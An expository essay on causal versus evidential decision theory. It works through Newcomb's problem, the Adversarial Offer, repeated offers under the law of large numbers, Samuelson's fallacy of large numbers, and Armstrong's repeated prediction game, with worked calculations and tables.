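# Repeated adversarial offers and long-run loss for causal decision theorists

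## The single offer and two ways of valuing it

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on choosing it. The two agree about most decisions. For example, studying makes a student more likely to pass and is also evidence that she will pass, so both theories make the same recommendation. Their recommendations can differ when somebody has predicted the choice and arranged the outcomes based on that prediction.

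Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969. In a recent version, a seller who can predict a causal decision theorist's choices offers him a purchase that he calculates to be profitable but that loses him money on average. The effect of repeating the offer a thousand times depends on details that the single offer doesn't specify. This report begins with the single offer and the older puzzle it builds on.

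### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor examined her and put the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that she would take that box alone. He is usually right, and she knows all this.

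Suppose he is right 95% of the time, the figure that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses in its worked example. Conditional on taking one box, the agent can expect 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. Conditional on taking both, she can expect 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box. A causalist instead starts with the probability q that the million is already there. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so she should take both.

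With these prizes, the evidential sum favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this point to defend CDT. He describes predictors who only exploit statistical patterns among the participants, and argues that taking both boxes is plainly right against such predictors.

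In general form, the two theories assign an act A these values:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Here u is the utility of an outcome, S ranges over the possible states of the world, and K ranges over the ways things outside the agent's influence might be, including how outcomes depend on her acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits the second formula to David Lewis. The two sides disagree only about whether the act should change the probabilities, as it can in the evidentialist's P(S | A) but not in the causalist's P(K).

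Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the same contrast in statistical notation. E(U | A = a) is the average utility among the people who in fact choose a, while E(U(a)) is the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made everyone choose a.

When a causalist values an act, she ignores the evidence that the act itself provides. A simple case in the textbook makes this practice look natural. Someone has tossed a coin to decide whether to fill a box or leave it empty. If you are certain that taking the box will not change what is inside, then any uncertainty about what you would get by taking it is just uncertainty about what is in it. The causalist treats the opaque box in the same way because, although her choice may be evidence about the contents, it does not change them.

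Critics of CDT have long pointed out that one-boxers tend to leave Newcomb's problem with more money. The usual reply is that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options to begin with. Even if that reply fails, the causalist loses nothing and goes home at least $1,000 richer. Charging her to play would not easily change that, because if she is certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice and left the opaque box empty, she will pay no more than the $1,000 she can count on.

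### The Adversarial Offer

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case in which the causalist voluntarily loses money. They thought this would be a stronger objection than a case in which he merely earns less than a rival, for two reasons. First, any decision theory does badly in a problem that rewards people simply for holding some other theory, but such rewards don't provide a general way to make an agent lose money when he could walk away for free. Second, a causalist may dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody will ever face him with it, whereas a scheme that takes his money gives whoever receives it a motive to set it up.

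They called their case the Adversarial Offer. There are two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may purchase one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both parties believe that her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the expected amount of money. The buyer's net result depends on what the seller predicted:

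| | Seller predicted no purchase | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the seller can predict the outcome of any randomising device the buyer has. A buyer with a coin the seller couldn't predict could toss it to pick a box and make a profit on average, so that case needs separate treatment.

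The evidentialist values each box by its conditional expected value, given that he buys it. If the buyer takes B1, it contains $3 only if the seller failed to predict that he would. This happens with probability 0.25, so the box is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and the buyer loses $0.25 after paying $1. The same is true of B2. Buying neither box is worth $0, so the evidentialist buys neither.

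For the causal expected value, let p0, p1 and p2 be the probabilities that the buyer gives to the seller's having predicted no purchase, B1 and B2. These exhaust the possibilities, so p0 + p1 + p2 = 1. Box B1 is full if she predicted no purchase or B2, which has probability p0 + p2. Box B2 is full with probability p0 + p1. Adding the two gives

(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0,

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below 1/2. At least one of the boxes is therefore full with probability 1/2 or more, and buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50. The causalist buys.

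If the buyer is sure that the seller expects him to buy a box but has no idea which one, then p0 = 0 and p1 = p2 = 0.5. Each box is full with probability 0.5 and is worth $1.50, so each purchase has a causal expected value of +$0.50. This is the least favourable belief he could have, so no assignment of probabilities to her prediction makes him decline. If he thinks she more likely predicted B1, buying B2 has a causal expected value above +$0.50. If he thinks she may have predicted no purchase, the boxes look better still, and at p0 = 1 he is certain that both are full.

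The two sums can both be right about the same population. Suppose that half of 400 buyers take B1 and half take B2, and that whenever the seller predicts wrongly, she predicts the other box. Of the 200 who take B1, 150 find it empty and 50 find it full. Of the 200 who take B2, 150 leave a full B1 and 50 leave an empty one. B1 was therefore full for 50 + 150 = 200 of the 400 buyers, which is the causalist's one half. Among those who bought it, B1 was full for 50 of 200, which is the evidentialist's one quarter. Those 200 purchases produce 50 gains of $2 and 150 losses of $1, an average loss of $0.25 per purchase.

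The evidentialist and the causalist disagree about which group a buyer should consider when deciding. The evidentialist says the 200, because he will be one of them if he buys B1. The causalist replies that yesterday's prediction is settled, that he does not yet know what it was, and that buying B1 will not empty the box.

The prize need not be exactly $3 either. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who guesses which box the buyer will take even slightly better than chance can profit from some version of the scheme. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the prize must be above $2, so that the causalist buys, and below $2/(1 − 2ε), so that she profits. At 75% accuracy, any prize between $2 and $4 works.

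The scheme resembles two other cases. In Death in Damascus, a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already predicted where he will be. In the Frustrater, which Borchert and Spencer compare with Newcomb's problem in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, the agent picks one of two boxes or an envelope. The envelope always holds $40, and the boxes together hold $100, arranged to frustrate her. Neither case leaves the causalist with an expected financial loss, which the scheme produces by adding a price. The assumption of risk neutrality matters in such cases too. Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that a causalist who dislikes risk can avoid the trouble in the Frustrater.

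### Regret once the dollar is paid

The causalist loses his optimism once he has bought B1, because his purchase is then part of his evidence and he has no reason to ignore it. He now thinks that the box is empty with probability 0.75 and that its expected value is $0.75. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, he now shares the view of the deal that the seller held all along. He can foresee this change before he buys, since he knows the rules.

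Decision theorists call a choice ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected value once the agent knows he is making it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but none of the buyer's options in the Adversarial Offer is. If the buyer knows that he is taking B1, then B2 is full with probability at least 0.75, and he would rather have B2. If he knows that he is taking B2, he would rather have B1. If he knows that he is declining, the seller has probably foreseen that and filled both boxes, so the buyer would rather buy one.

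Causalists disagree about how much this regret matters. Frank Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against a choice. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, does not. He argues that a rational agent need only maximise causal expected value using beliefs that reflect all the available evidence, and that in some outlandish cases the agent is sure to regret whatever he does. There is also a dispute about which beliefs the agent should use. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer's "orthodox" CDT uses the probabilities the buyer held before he began to deliberate. Schwarz prefers a version on which the buyer could not rationally settle on either box. For now, the buyer is the orthodox one, who does the calculation above and pays.

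### Expected loss and sure loss

A buyer whose expected loss is $0.25 loses $1 with probability 3/4 and gains $2 with probability 1/4. The result of one round therefore proves nothing about the value of the offer, and many causalists would be pleased with theirs.

The objection that the buyer expects to lose relies on his conditional expectation, and whether to choose by conditional expectations is exactly what critics and defenders of CDT disagree about. A causalist can say that the purchase was good by the expectation he thinks relevant to the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant this difficulty and observe that a Dutch book, a set of transactions that together guarantee a loss, would be more convincing, because nobody needs a theory of expectation to see what is wrong with it.

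A perfect predictor would guarantee that the buyer loses money, since the box he chose would always be empty. If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, the seller needs a more elaborate scheme to guarantee a loss. The seller might sell the box and then, for a small fee, let the regretful buyer return it. But a buyer who foresees that he will return the box may not buy it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra step before the sale instead. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead, and he cannot bind himself on Monday to decline. On Monday he values that purchase as an outside observer would, at −$0.25, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have kept it by refusing both offers.

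This is a sure loss, but it takes two decisions on different days to produce, which gives the causalist something new to contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational. Someone who holds that view can ask which of the two decisions behind the $0.20 loss was the mistake.

Repeating the offer is another way to turn the disputed expected loss into an actual one. The seller is still fallible and each round still has only one decision, but she keeps coming back. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent trials with the same distribution approaches their expected value. If the rounds are like that and the buyer keeps buying, his average result should settle near −$0.25 a round, and his chance of finishing ahead should shrink towards zero.

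But a buyer who gets a long series of offers may see which boxes turned out to be empty, and what he does in one round may affect what the seller predicts in the next. A second offer may therefore be a different decision from the first, even if the boxes, the price and the prize are the same. Neal makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that only the money from a single episode matters, and adds that this probably means no participant should play twice. Whether a repeat buyer is bound to lose or has a way to stop depends on when the seller makes her predictions and what he can learn between rounds.

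## A thousand offers with every prediction made in advance

Suppose the seller plans a thousand rounds with one buyer. On Sunday she writes down a prediction for every round, fills a thousand pairs of boxes accordingly and locks the room. From Monday on, the buyer works through the pairs in order and buys either B1 or B2 from each for $1. He opens the boxes only after the last round, so until then he doesn't know whether he is making or losing money. His purchases can't affect what is in later pairs.

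For some buyers, the seller could easily make every prediction in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller knows. She could run a copy of it through all thousand rounds to see what it will buy. Her predictions would then always be right, so to lower her accuracy to 75%, she could toss two coins for each round and write down the wrong box whenever both land tails. Because she tosses the coins again for each round, an error in one round doesn't change the chance of an error in the next.

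In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells separates the rounds with a stronger assumption. The agents face Newcomb's problem every month, but they forget the earlier months and always believe they are deciding only once. The buyer with a thousand boxes can know about all thousand rounds, as long as he doesn't see the results while he is still buying.

### From an expected loss to a near-certain one

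The weak form of the law of large numbers is enough for this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it roughly as follows. If independent trials have the same distribution, with expected value μ, then for any margin ε above zero, the probability that the average result lies within ε of μ approaches 1 as the number of trials grows.

The mean result of a round is the −$0.25 already worked out. With a 1/4 chance of gaining $2 and a 3/4 chance of losing $1, the spread around it is

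variance: 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.25² = 1.6875

standard deviation: √1.6875 ≈ $1.30

Any average less than $0.25 from −$0.25 is below zero, so with a margin of $0.25, the probability that the buyer ends with a loss approaches 1.

A theorem about the limit doesn't settle what happens in the first thousand rounds. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* illustrates this with a strategy of choosing the worst option in the first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions and the best one in every decision after that. Its average converges to the same value as that of choosing the best option from the start. We therefore have to calculate the result for a series of a definite length separately.

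If the buyer bought n boxes and k of them were full, his net gain is 3k − n dollars. He comes out ahead only if more than a third of his boxes were full, but he should expect a quarter of them to be.

| Rounds | Expected result | Standard deviation | Full boxes needed to be ahead | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.25 | $1.30 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | −$2.50 | $4.11 | 4 | 22% |
| 100 | −$25 | $12.99 | 34 | 3% |
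| 1,000 | −$250 | $41.08 | 334 | about 2 in a billion |

The causalist's chance of being ahead rises at first, from 25% after one round to 44% after two, because one full box out of two leaves him $1 up. A seller who wants to show him his mistake should therefore continue past two rounds.

Over longer series, luck is less likely to offset the buyer's loss, because the expected loss grows in proportion to n while the standard deviation of the total grows only in proportion to √n. After a thousand rounds the expected loss is $250 and the standard deviation is about $41, so the buyer has a 95% chance of being between about $170 and $330 poorer. After ten thousand rounds the expected loss is $2,500 and the standard deviation is about $130.

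The chance of a loss reaches 99% when the expected loss is about 2.33 standard deviations of the total. By the usual normal approximation that takes

n ≈ (2.33 × 1.30 / 0.25)² ≈ 147,

or roughly 150 rounds.

Any edge over chance lets the seller ruin the causalist in the long run, but if the edge is small, the run has to be very long. Suppose she is right only 51% of the time and a full box holds $2.02, a prize Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme allows for that accuracy. A causalist who thinks B1 and B2 equally likely to be full values either purchase at 0.5 × $2.02 − $1 = +$0.01. The conditional expected value is 0.49 × $2.02 − $1 = −$0.0102, with a standard deviation of about $1.01. After a thousand rounds, this buyer still has about a 36% chance of being ahead, and after ten thousand, about 16%. It takes about 53,000 rounds for the chance of a loss to reach 99%. At one offer a day, that is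 145 years, and his expected loss by then is only about $540.

A much larger edge than that is plausible, at least when the predictor can study people's habits. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

### Two averages from the same thousand boxes

When the series is over, suppose that somebody opens every box, including the thousand that the buyer left behind. He bought B1 in 500 rounds and B2 in the other 500. As in the earlier example of 400 buyers, whenever the seller was wrong she had predicted the other box. The typical record for B1 looks like this:

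| | Rounds | B1 full | Result per round of buying B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which he bought B1 | 500 | 125 | −$0.25 |
| Rounds in which he bought B2 | 500 | 375 | +$1.25 (had he bought B1) |
| All rounds | 1,000 | 500 | +$0.50 (had he always bought B1) |

The record for B2 is the same with the labels exchanged.

The −$0.25 is the average over the purchases the buyer made, and it matches the conditional expected value. The +$0.50 is the average over all rounds of what B1 contained minus its price, whether or not he bought it, and it matches the causal expected value. By the law of large numbers, a longer series would bring each average closer to its own expected value, but would not bring the two averages closer together.

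Given how the seller actually filled the boxes, a buyer who always took B1 would have made about $500, and so would a buyer who always took B2. The real buyer switched between them and lost $250. If he had taken the other box each time, he would have made $1,250. These figures are what different purchases would have earned from boxes that were already full or empty. They don't show that he could have made money by resolving to always buy B1, since the seller would probably have noticed the resolution on Sunday.

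The result doesn't depend on an even split between B1 and B2. Suppose he had bought B1 in 900 rounds and B2 in the other 100. B1 would have been full in 225 of the 900 and 75 of the 100. Buying B1 every time would then have lost $0.10 a round, while buying B2 every time would have made $1.10. Exactly one box in each pair is full, so the two figures always add up to $1.00, and at least one of them must be $0.50 or more. The same argument, with degrees of belief in place of frequencies, proves that a causalist buys in the single offer. A buyer who learned from his results could track either average, and the choice would matter a great deal.

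### What is left to dispute

On Sunday night, a causalist and an evidentialist will both predict that the buyer will have lost about $250 by the end. The buyer can predict this himself, as he did in the version with a cancellation fee. The two sides can also agree about how many boxes are full and what he would have earned by buying other ones. They disagree about which of the two averages should guide him when he faces a pair of boxes.

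Wells points out that the expected return on an option, as people use the phrase in arguments about Newcomb's problem, is its evidential expected value. Saying that a rational agent picks the option with the best expected return therefore doesn't settle the matter, because it brings back the dispute about conditional expectations. A critic who multiplies −$0.25 by a thousand gets a larger loss but still hasn't given the causal decision theorist a reason to use that number.

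Still, the causalist is in a worse position here than in Newcomb's problem. There, someone who takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 can say that he would have got nothing by taking one. The buyer can't say that declining would have left him worse off, because declining pays $0 whatever the seller predicted. If he is confident that he will lose $250 overall, he must also be confident that he would have done $250 better by declining every time. That is a claim about what his acts would cause, so he can't dismiss it as mere correlation.

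He can say that the claim is about the purchases he will in fact make, and that he doesn't yet know which ones those are while he is choosing. Given his probabilities at that point, either box is worth buying. Even when he starts to regret his choice, his first preference is to buy the other box, and his second is to decline.

I find this reply consistent but uncomfortable.

A candid causalist might put it that way himself, because on every round he has to set aside a firm belief about what he will buy. The single offer already raised the question of whether a rational agent may do this.

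### When the seller's errors come together

Giving the seller an accuracy of 75% in each round does not make the rounds independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of dependence is medical: if one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail as well, because resistant bacteria have spread. A seller's errors can cluster too. Perhaps she reads half of all people perfectly and the other half not at all, in which case she guesses between the two boxes. If a buyer can't tell which kind of person he is, her accuracy for him in any one round is

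0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The single offer is unchanged. The conditional expected value of a purchase is still −$0.25, and the causalist still buys. But a long series now has two likely outcomes. If she can read him, he loses $1 every time and ends $1,000 down. If she is guessing, about half his boxes are full and he ends about $500 up, with a standard deviation of $47. The expected result is still −$250, but hardly any series ends near it. Repetition makes a profit more likely here. The chance of being ahead rises from 25% after one round to 41% after ten and 50% after a hundred or more.

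More generally, if the seller's accuracy a stays the same throughout the series, the buyer's average settles near 2 − 3a dollars a round, which is zero when a is two thirds. Clustered errors therefore help him only if there is a real chance that she is less than two-thirds accurate with him. If her accuracy is equally likely to be 70% or 80%, his average settles near −$0.10 or −$0.40, so he loses in the long run either way.

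With clustered errors, even an evidentialist might start buying if she could open each box straight away, because a single full box would prove that the seller was guessing. Buying in round one has an expected loss of $0.25, but it gives her a one-in-four chance of discovering that the remaining 999 rounds are worth $0.50 each to her. She would therefore refuse a single offer but accept the same offer at the start of a series, and neither side could treat that purchase as a mistake.

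### Limited funds and a thousand separate buyers

The buyer needs $1,000 to be sure of finishing the series. Suppose he has only $100 and must stop when it is gone. If the series had no end, he would go broke after 400 rounds on average against the original seller, whose errors are independent. Stopping when he runs out of money caps his loss at $100, but it doesn't improve his chance of finishing ahead, because he can no longer recover by playing on.

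Someone with limited funds can also go broke on good bets. If the seller merely guesses, every purchase favours the buyer, but a buyer who starts with $5 still has about a 9% chance of eventually going broke, and one who starts with $1 has a 62% chance. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives a more extreme case, in which someone with £1 may repeatedly stake everything he has on a fair coin that pays back three times the stake if he wins. Causalists and evidentialists agree that each bet has a positive expected value, but anyone who keeps accepting is practically certain to end up with nothing.

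So near-certain ruin in the long run does not by itself show that an agent misjudged the individual bets. In the coin game, ruin comes from staking everything each time, so that one loss ends the game. This can't explain the losses of the buyer of boxes, since he never stakes more than $1.

If a thousand people each face one round, instead of one buyer facing them all, the seller's position is the same as before. She expects a profit of $250, with a standard deviation of $41. About 250 of the buyers gain $2 and about 750 lose $1, but each buyer has at most a 75% chance of losing. If the thousand agreed beforehand to share their results equally, each would almost certainly lose about $0.25. The law of large numbers makes the seller's profit nearly certain in both cases, but it makes a buyer's loss nearly certain only if he buys many times or pools his results with others.

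### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalled offering some colleagues a bet over lunch. They could name a side of a coin, win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets, since the law of averages would make him virtually sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the expected gain from the hundred bets at $5,000 and the chance of losing money at about 1 in 2,300.

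Samuelson thought the colleague had reasoned badly, and proved a theorem to show it. Suppose a person who maximises expected utility would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to. After 99 bets he would refuse the hundredth, however the others had gone, so a package of 100 is worse for him than a package of 99. The same reasoning makes 99 worse than 98, and so on down to no bets. Samuelson's colleague could not leave halfway or learn from early tosses, and the buyer in the clean series likewise gets his results only at the end.

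Somebody who finds a single Adversarial Offer debatable but thinks that a thousand of them plainly refute CDT is reasoning like the colleague, except that he faced a near-certain gain and the buyer here faces a near-certain loss. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, notes that if utility is linear in money and the bets are independent, an expected utility maximiser gives each bet the same value alone or in a series. A thousand purchases are worth −$250 on the conditional calculation and at least +$500 on the causal one. The series therefore gives a risk-neutral buyer no reason to refuse that a single offer didn't already give.

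The near-certainty of a loss also relies on the evidentialist's way of calculating, because the figure of 2 in a billion is conditional on the purchases the buyer makes. Suppose he must hand in a list of a thousand purchases, and he regards each prediction as a separate coin toss between B1 and B2. On the causalist's calculation, each box on any list he might write is full with probability 1/2. He expects 500 full boxes and needs only 334 to make a profit, so he is practically certain that the list will make one. Repetition magnifies the causalist's expected gain of $0.50 per purchase just as much as the evidentialist's expected loss of $0.25.

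In fact, a causalist who thinks B1 and B2 equally likely to be full sees each round as Samuelson's bet at a hundredth of the size: an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1. This matters if he dislikes risk. Thoma discusses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, one round is worth

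−$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25,

and the causalist declines. Yet Thoma reports that an agent with these attitudes accepts any package of three or more of Samuelson's bets. The same causalist would therefore turn down one Adversarial Offer and sign up for a hundred, after which his chance of being ahead is about 3%. The escape that Solomon found for risk-averse causalists in the Frustrater may not survive repetition.

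Whether he buys box after box depends on how he plans. Thoma distinguishes a resolute agent, who picks the best plan for the whole series and sticks to it, from a sophisticated one, who predicts his own later choices and reasons backwards from the last. The resolute agent buys every time. The sophisticated agent sees that he would refuse the last box, then the one before it, and so buys none. But if he doesn't know which round will be the last, he may be unable to start this backward reasoning, and so may buy.

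Stefánsson also criticizes Samuelson's theorem, tracing it to a principle called Event-Wise Dominance. In this setting, the principle requires that if you would rather not add another bet whatever the results of the earlier ones, you should prefer the smaller package. Stefánsson denies that risk-averse people must follow this principle to be rational. The results of the first 99 bets leave open whether the hundredth will win, and if it wins, the larger package is better. A person may therefore have a reason to judge a package differently from its parts.

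Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, objects that few utility functions satisfy Samuelson's assumption that the person's willingness to bet doesn't change as he wins or loses. Samuelson had warned in a footnote that a long series might be acceptable if the single bet became acceptable at higher incomes. Wilkinson argues that, for a wide class of utility functions, enough repetitions make the agent rank two gambles by their expected value. But this can take thousands of repetitions. If utility is the square root of value, an agent who must choose between a sure 1 and a 1% chance of 101 still prefers the sure thing after 2,540 repetitions.

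Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, is closer to Samuelson's view. Whelan considers people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, and assumes they could cover their losses even if they lost every bet. Such a person may need more wealth to accept many bets than to accept one. With one common utility function, the minimum wealth is $401 for a single bet of Samuelson's kind and $1,103 for eleven. This is hard to reconcile with Wilkinson's result, though Wilkinson, unlike Whelan, lets the number of bets grow without limit.

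Some agents care about how the possible results are spread out, and these replies give them a reason to treat a series differently from a single round. But such agents need probabilities to work out the spread, and with the causalist's probabilities, a longer series can make buying look safer. The replies therefore don't give a reason against buying that a causalist must accept.

Samuelson did think his colleague was close to a good idea. Taking a hundred bets of the original size adds risks together, while dividing one bet into a hundred smaller ones reduces risk, so the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. The seller can likewise divide her offer into a thousand, each with a price of a tenth of a cent and a prize of three tenths of a cent. The buyer still stakes $1 in total, and his expected loss is still $0.25. But the standard deviation falls from $1.30 to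 about 4 cents, so he will almost certainly lose close to $0.25. This is probably the best use of repetition for a critic of CDT, because it removes the 25% chance of a $2 gain that made the single purchase look like an ordinary gamble, without raising the stakes. However, a risk-neutral causalist never relied on that chance in particular, so he can keep buying for the same reason as before.

Even this loss is not quite certain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia stresses, the laws of large numbers establish only high probabilities, so all thousand boxes could still be full. Samuelson made the same point about casinos, which can set the odds in their favour but can never rule out a run of luck that bankrupts them. "Epsilon ain't zero," he wrote. A Dutch book, such as the sale with a cancellation fee, guarantees a loss.

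## Armstrong's game, which goes on until the player wins or leaves

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a game in which the player sees the result of each round before the next begins and may leave whenever he likes. Unlike a buyer who opens his boxes only after the last round, this player has results to learn from. Like Oesterheld and Conitzer, Armstrong wanted a case in which CDT's poor performance is more obvious than in Newcomb's problem. He also wanted it to be easier to grasp than Death in Damascus.

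In each round the player says "zero", says "one" or leaves. If his answer matches the predictor's prediction, he loses 1 and the game repeats. If it differs, he gains 3 and the game ends. Leaving also ends the game, with a payoff of 0. Armstrong states the payoffs in utility, but for a risk-neutral player they could equally be in dollars. Armstrong requires only that the player's answer has no causal influence on the prediction, so the predictor doesn't have to make it before the player speaks.

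As with the boxes, a causalist can always find an answer that he thinks she predicted with probability 1/2 or less. If he gives that answer, the round is worth at least

0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1.

Leaving is worth $0, so he plays. If he loses, he faces the same three options again, and the same argument applies whatever he now believes about her next prediction.

### How much the player loses

Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same in every round, with independent errors. A player who never leaves will lose q/(1 − q) rounds on average before he wins one, so his expected total is

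3 − q/(1 − q).

Three losses and then a win leave the player even, so he ends behind only if he loses at least four rounds before winning, which has probability q⁴.

| Accuracy | Average number of rounds | Expected total | Chance of ending behind | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | +$2 | 6% | 88% |
| 75% | 4 | $0 | 32% | 58% |
| 90% | 10 | −$6 | 66% | 27% |
| 99% | 100 | −$96 | 96% | 3% |

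Armstrong's game is exactly fair when the predictor is 75% accurate, whereas the seller of boxes made a profit at that accuracy, because a win in Armstrong's game pays the player $3 instead of $2. Most players finish ahead, but a minority have long losing runs, and their losses offset the others' gains. Against a perfect predictor, the player never wins, so the game ends only if they leave.

The law of large numbers explains little of this. At 90% accuracy, a single round has an expected result of 3 − 4 × 0.9 = −$0.60, and the average game lasts ten rounds, which gives the −$6 in the table. If the player had to play exactly ten rounds, his expected total would still be −$6, but he would finish ahead only 7% of the time, compared with 27% in Armstrong's game. Ending the game at the first win improves his chance of a small profit, but it also limits him to one win without limiting the number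 of losses.

The results also don't cluster around their average, unlike those after a thousand boxes. At 90% accuracy the expected loss is $6 and the standard deviation of the total is about $9.50; at 99% the figures are $96 and about $99.50. A loss is close to certain at 99% because the player can win only once, for $3, and will usually have lost far more than that by then. The law of large numbers would matter if he played the whole game many times, or if many people each played it once.

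### Players who look ahead

The $1 figure is the value of the current round only. A player who plans ahead must also decide what later rounds are worth, since a match leads to another round.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a version of CDT for a series of decisions. Their agent values each later choice in the same way as the present one, as an intervention that carries no information about anything it doesn't cause. If the player always thinks the two predictions equally likely, the value V of the whole game is then

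V = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 + V), so V = $2.

This player is even keener to play than one who thinks only of the current round, and he never leaves.

But a causalist can also treat his later choices as events to predict, as the buyer did on Monday when he paid to cancel Tuesday's sale. If the predictor is 90% accurate and the player expects to keep playing until he wins, he expects the rounds after this one to cost him $6. Playing now is worth

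0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 − 6) = −$2,

so he leaves. Leaving now really does prevent the later losses, which makes this a causal reason. The trouble is that he should expect to reason in the same way next round. If he is going to leave then, the later rounds will cost him nothing, the current one is worth $1 again, and he should play.

A player who knows which round is the last can work backwards to a definite plan. At 90% accuracy, he plays if he has one, two, three or four rounds left, and leaves if he has five. With six left he plays, because he knows he will leave after a loss. The pattern repeats every five rounds, so he never plays more than four. The endless losses in Armstrong's game therefore require a player who values each round by itself, or who treats his later choices as interventions too.

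*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper 2020) describes a similar game with boxes. Before each round the predictor puts −$1 in the box she expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other. Casper writes that a CDT agent will keep volunteering for this game although it loses every time. But in Casper's version the agent chooses whether to play before it chooses a box. A causalist who foresees that the predictor will anticipate his pick can value the game at −$1 and decline to play, for the same reason that the Monday buyer paid to cancel. In Armstrong's game the causalist has no earlier chance to decline, because he chooses between "zero", "one" and leaving in a single step.

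### What the player can learn

Armstrong concludes that a CDT agent can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting it, and will keep playing and losing forever. He adds that the agent can readily believe that the predictor predicts everybody else perfectly.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a causalist can use his past losses to estimate his chance of losing again. Suppose he starts by regarding every level of predictor accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n matches in a row, the standard calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next round will also be a match. After twenty losses that is 21/22, or about 95%. If a bystander offered him a side bet on whether he would lose the next round, he could price it as well as anyone.

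Everitt and his co-authors show where this knowledge drops out of the decision. They call the facts that the agent can't observe the hidden state, s. In Armstrong's game, s would include the prediction. The two theories calculate the probability of a result as follows:

EDT: Σ P(s | past, present act) × P(result | s, past, present act)

CDT: Σ P(s | past) × P(result | s, past, present act)

Past acts count as evidence about s in both formulas, and the only difference is whether the present act does too. After twenty losses, a player who has no idea what he is about to say might have these beliefs about the next round:

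| | She predicted "zero" | She predicted "one" |
|---|---|---|
| He says "zero" | 48% | 2% |
| He says "one" | 2% | 48% |

The evidentialist and the causalist agree on every number in the table but value saying "zero" differently. The evidentialist looks only at the top row, where a match accounts for 48 of the 50 percentage points, so she values the round at about −$0.82. The causalist looks at the column totals, which are 50% each, and values the round at +$1.

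An evidentialist with the same starting beliefs is willing to play at first. She values a round at $1 at the start and at $0.33 after one loss. After two losses she is indifferent between playing and leaving, and after three she leaves, so she loses at most $3. Armstrong likewise expects an EDT agent to quit after a few tries.

Studying the predictions more closely doesn't help the causalist either. Suppose he expects her to predict whichever answer she has predicted more often, so he says the other one, and he says "zero" when the two are tied. He begins with "zero", and she has predicted it. He then says "one", and she has predicted that as well. Her predictions are tied again, so he goes back to "zero". He may notice that they alternate and try to exploit it, but an accurate predictor will have foreseen that too, so any pattern he finds stops holding as soon as he uses it.

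A causalist can learn that the predictor is good at predicting him, but as long as he remains orthodox and evaluates one round at a time, he can't count that knowledge as a reason to leave.

### Is this agent a straw man?

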